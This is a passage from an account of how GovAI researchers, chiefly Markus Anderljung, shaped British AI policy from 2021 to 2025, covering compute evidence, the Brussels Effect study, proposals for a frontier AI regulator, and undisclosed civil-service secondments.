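4. Test the safety and security of computer and AI systems throughout their working lives (£200,000 a year).
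5. Change the Ministry of Defence's definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which was so demanding that no system then in development would meet it.

None of the five recommendations calls for an AI law or puts a duty on AI companies. The contributors expected better monitoring to inform regulation later, but in 2021 they mostly wanted the government to know more about AI and to be careful with its own systems. Their second recommendation included placing specialists in AI governance and ethics inside the civil service. The Brexit Opportunities Unit did roughly that the following spring when it took Anderljung and Schuett on secondment, though no source links the secondments to the recommendation.

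### The policy team and the missing reply

By 1 August 2022 Anderljung was leading GovAI's new policy team, which included Schuett and Lennart Heim, a compute specialist. Anderljung wrote that the team would mainly work out what governments and AI companies should do over the next few years to prepare for advanced AI. It would do some advising and advocacy but leave most of that to other organisations. He expected the work to be most useful to AI companies and to the American, British and EU governments.

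The team's first subjects were compute, the internal governance of AI companies, and regulation. One open question Anderljung listed under regulation was whether foundation models should be "a regulatory target".

That August, Anderljung also said that GovAI would probably respond to the government's policy paper on AI regulation. GovAI does not appear to have published a response, though it may have sent one privately. A signed response would have been the most direct statement of GovAI's view of a policy its own staff had advised on. The closest substitute is the evidence it sent to a different government review that same week.

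### Evidence on compute, August 2022

An independent panel carried out the Future of Compute Review to study how much computing power Britain would need. Heim and Anderljung sent the panel GovAI's evidence on 5 August. They reported that the compute used to train notable AI systems had been doubling every six months and had grown 55 million-fold in 12 years. The best supercomputer had become only 245 times more powerful in the same period, so most of the growth came from companies spending more on chips and running them for longer.

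They argued that compute could help a government decide how much care an AI system needs. Systems trained with more compute tend to perform better, which gives them more uses, including harmful ones. Better data also improves performance, but compute is easy to count, while there is no agreed measure of data quality.

Most of their recommendations follow from this. If the government set up a fund to give researchers compute, the fund should have tiers, with more checks on how projects handled risk as they asked for more compute. Outside researchers should be able to examine the most powerful models, which private companies were building and universities could no longer afford to train. Developers of models that could be seriously misused should keep them on their own servers and let people use them through an online interface, so that they can watch for abuse and block it.

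Heim and Anderljung illustrated the last point with a real case. Scientists had used an AI system for discovering drugs to search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It found several that it predicted to be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A developer running such a system on its own servers could withhold any result above a set level of toxicity, but would lose that control once it released the model for anyone to download.

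The other two recommendations were less contentious. One was that the review should ask whether academics would be better off with compute or with money to spend as they liked. The other was that Britain should work with allies to secure its supply of chips.

In a remark on AI regulation in the submission, Heim and Anderljung said they expected that regulatory burdens should start to scale with a system's capabilities, among other things, "in coming decades", and that compute could become an important way of setting those burdens. Anderljung was therefore publicly looking beyond the regulation of uses within months of advising the unit and less than three weeks after the policy paper came out. He was describing a long-term prospect, however, and did not call for new rules in 2022.

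### Whether Britain could diverge

In the same month, Anderljung published a study relevant to the idea of a separate British approach. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) asked whether the EU's planned AI Act would change AI products and laws outside the EU. This influence is known as the Brussels Effect, and it has two forms. In the *de facto* form, companies also sell their EU-compliant products in other countries because that is cheaper than making a second version. In the *de jure* form, other governments copy the EU's rules.

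They tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the Act. Five conditions make the *de facto* form more likely:

- The EU market is too big for companies to abandon, and the companies serving it also sell elsewhere.
- The EU's rules are stricter than those of other countries.
- The EU has the expertise to write rules that companies can follow and officials can enforce.
- Customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product somewhat dearer or worse.
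- Making two versions is expensive, for instance because the developer would have to split them early and maintain both.

These conditions hold only for some products. Siegmann and Anderljung expected a *de facto* effect for medical devices, some systems for managing workers and certain legal technology. They thought it less likely for systems that assess whether people can repay a loan, because those markets are more regional.

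The summary of their findings does not discuss Britain, but the implications are fairly clear. Looser British rules would make little difference to a medical AI product that a multinational company had already built to EU standards, but more to a lender's credit-scoring system built for British customers. The authors also thought countries that trade heavily with the EU were especially likely to copy its rules, and Britain is one of them. If their argument is right, Britain could write its own rules, but doing so would have less effect than ministers suggested. Several respondents to the government's consultation made a similar point.

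Siegmann and Anderljung thanked audiences from September 2021 for their comments, so the research was well under way before the secondment. Anderljung was already studying the limits of Britain's freedom to diverge when he joined the Brexit Opportunities Unit. It is not known whether he raised the subject there.

Siegmann and Anderljung had also suggested that the effect might extend to foundation models, although the original proposal for the Act did not class them as high-risk. Their later summary for the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, *The Brussels Effect and AI* (2023), reported that EU lawmakers had recently moved to add requirements for such models.

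### From uses to development, 2023

In its final report in 2023, the compute panel backed a national AI research resource to give academics more computing power. Several people who had given evidence in favour of the idea were still disappointed. Whittlestone and four colleagues, including Anderljung and Heim, complained that the panel had written only one short paragraph on the risks of compute-heavy AI and made no practical recommendations for dealing with them.

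They repeated the case for tiered access and for letting academics study companies' models. They also proposed that companies report very large training runs, and perhaps one day need a licence for them. Firms that rent out computing power would check who was buying very large amounts, as banks check their customers to prevent money laundering. They argued that compute suited this kind of control because a few suppliers provide it, officials can measure it and nobody can easily copy it. These controls would affect only the largest projects.

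Whittlestone and colleagues wrote in a personal capacity, not on behalf of GovAI. One of the five worked at OpenAI, and they quoted its chief executive, Sam Altman, in support of governments having insight into large training runs. His support suggests that at least one leading company could accept the idea. It is also a reason for some caution, since an established company may gain from rules that its challengers would find harder to meet.

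In June 2023, GovAI proposed that leading AI companies share information with the Office for AI so that officials could make policy ahead of new developments.

In July, Anderljung, Barnhart, Korinek and colleagues (2023) went further in *Frontier AI Regulation*, calling for rules on how companies develop frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, as well as on how it is used. They were concerned that such models could have capabilities that threaten public safety, for example by helping someone carry out a cyberattack or a biological attack. The co-authors included Whittlestone and Leung, who had contributed with Anderljung to the 2021 chapter, in which the three asked the government to watch AI more closely.

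Ritchie and colleagues give the practical argument for the idea. The compute needed for the most capable models was growing about fourfold a year, and only a few companies could afford it, so a government could supervise a handful of models and leave almost everyone else alone.

In its white paper, then four months old, the government had put off specific rules for foundation models. Anderljung's position overlapped with the government's, since he also wanted rules on uses of AI. They disagreed mainly about whether Britain should wait to make rules for the models themselves, and the government's consultation response of February 2024 narrowed that disagreement.

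In January 2024, GovAI held a round table on British AI policy with Demos, a London think tank. Seger (2024) compiled the background reading, *UK AI Strategy Beyond 2024*, which covered the government's main AI papers since 2017.

### The regulator proposed in 2025

Anderljung set out his position most fully in July 2025, in a history of British AI regulation written with Oliver Ritchie and Tom Rachman. The three approve of much that the government did after ChatGPT's release. They write that Britain held the first international AI Safety Summit in November 2023 and created the first AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests companies' models, and gave it far more money than its American and EU counterparts had. They also note that GovAI and the institute organised a conference together in November 2024, so GovAI is not a wholly detached judge of the institute.

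Ritchie and colleagues mainly criticise Britain for not turning leadership abroad into effective policy at home, under either the Conservatives or Labour. They suggest that Labour ministers may have held back for fear of losing investment, particularly from America.

They give three reasons for regulating development. The first is how fast the technology is improving. They calculate that the compute used to train the most capable models rose 786 million-fold between 2010 and May 2024. The same general abilities that make a model useful can also help a fraudster or an attacker.

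The second is that developers can do things their customers cannot. A developer knows more about how its model works and is better placed to assess what the model can do. It can also change the training data or teach the model to refuse dangerous requests.

The authors call their third reason more speculative. If much of the economy comes to depend on a few models, one fault could cause failures in many places at once. They compare these models to the largest banks, which governments supervise directly because so much else depends on them.

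A regulator would first need to know which companies it covers. Ritchie and colleagues suggest a threshold based on training compute. It could be fixed at 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic), which they say is more than any model released by then had used. Or it could move, covering every model trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest. They accept that compute alone will not be enough. Some newer models improve by doing more computing when they answer a question, which a measure of training compute misses. The regulator might therefore also have to consider a model's data, its number of users and any dangerous capabilities.

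Companies above the threshold would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft, and give relevant information to regulators, users and the businesses that build on their models. The information would be of some use to the bank in the earlier example, which has to answer for a model it did not train, but it would not settle who was liable for a biased loan decision. Existing discrimination law would cover that, after being updated to deal with automated decisions.

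The obligations are deliberately general. In *From Principles to Rules* (2024), Schuett, Anderljung and three co-authors describe principle-based regulation as setting high-level aims instead of prescribing specific behaviour. One of their examples is the principle that frontier AI systems should be "safe and secure". A more specific rule might require a company to run a particular test before release. The company could pass that test and still release a model that is dangerous in a way nobody foresaw when the rule was written. Under that principle, the company has to show that its model is safe, but it is less certain what will satisfy the regulator.

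The regulator would have expert staff and the power to enforce its decisions. Ritchie and colleagues lean towards keeping it separate from the AI Safety Institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025), because companies might cooperate less with scientists who could also punish them. The institute would advise the regulator, just as the National Cyber Security Centre provides expertise within government.

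### Objections and replies

Ritchie and colleagues report the criticism that regulating frontier AI would centralise power, but they do not answer it directly. The worry is that if only a few companies can meet the requirements, those companies and the officials who supervise them will control an important technology. The proposal's narrow scope spares small firms the paperwork, but it does not stop the rules from entrenching the leading firms. Ritchie and colleagues could reply that cost has already concentrated the industry, and that supervision checks power that companies hold anyway. How much the rules centralised power would depend largely on whether a new competitor could cross the threshold without years of delay.

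Other critics say that the risks are speculative. Ritchie and colleagues offer suggestive but limited evidence. They cite studies in which models at the level of GPT-4, released in March 2023, slightly improved a lay person's ability to carry out a biological attack, but not an expert's. OpenAI rated its later models o1 and o3 as a "medium" risk for chemical and biological weapons, which it defines as giving meaningful help to experts. OpenAI was judging its own products, so the ratings support the case for outside checks, but they do not establish that a disaster is likely.

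The objection that it is too early to legislate has had the most influence on British governments. In October 2023 Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, asked how the government could write sensible laws for something it did not yet fully understand. The paper proposes writing principles into the law and letting the regulator change the details. It also predicted that AI would advance at least as much before Britain could pass a bill as it had between GPT-4 and o3. That prediction was right, as models have since gone well beyond o3.

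Fast progress makes it riskier to delay legislation, but also easier to legislate for the wrong thing. General principles reduce that danger by leaving the difficult decisions, such as what counts as an intolerable risk, to the regulator. The plan therefore relies heavily on the regulator hiring good staff, which British regulators already found hard.

Ritchie and colleagues point out that many industries have rules at several stages, in reply to the common complaint that governments should regulate what people do with AI rather than the technology itself. For example, a drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough to sell, and a doctor must still prescribe it properly. The comparison is fair but limited, because a medicine has a few intended uses that regulators can test for, while a general-purpose model has a great many.

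They give more weight to the economic objections, including the argument that Britain shouldn't burden frontier AI if it matters so much for growth. They reply that most of the gains will come from people using AI, so Britain benefits more from widespread adoption than from light rules for the few companies that develop it. A serious accident could also turn the public against AI, as the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979 did with nuclear power in America.

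They concede that companies might leave Britain if it required something they did not already do, because the British market is fairly small. Drawing on Anderljung's work on the Brussels Effect, they think the EU is much more likely than Britain to set rules for the rest of the world. They would therefore base British requirements on the EU's and on the voluntary safety promises that leading companies made in 2024. This lowers the risk of companies leaving but limits how much safety the British rules would add. The main gain would be that a British regulator could hold companies to promises they could otherwise drop.

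GovAI has listed Anderljung as a vice-chair for the drafting of the EU's code of practice on general-purpose AI.

Ritchie and colleagues discuss the 2022 policy paper without saying that one of them, Anderljung, had advised the British government on secondment to the Cabinet Office shortly before it came out. They also thank Schuett for his help without mentioning the secondment. They repeat the Alan Turing Institute's findings that regulators lacked expertise, coordination and resources, so their account is not obviously protective of the paper. But readers could have judged it better if they had known about the secondment.

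### Former GovAI staff in government

Some people from GovAI later took government jobs. The best-known is Jade Leung, who left OpenAI in 2023 to join the government's Frontier AI Taskforce, which became the AI Safety Institute. She later became the institute's chief technology officer, and in 2025 she also became the prime minister's adviser on AI. She joined after the government had published the 2022 policy paper and the 2023 white paper, so her appointment cannot have influenced either.
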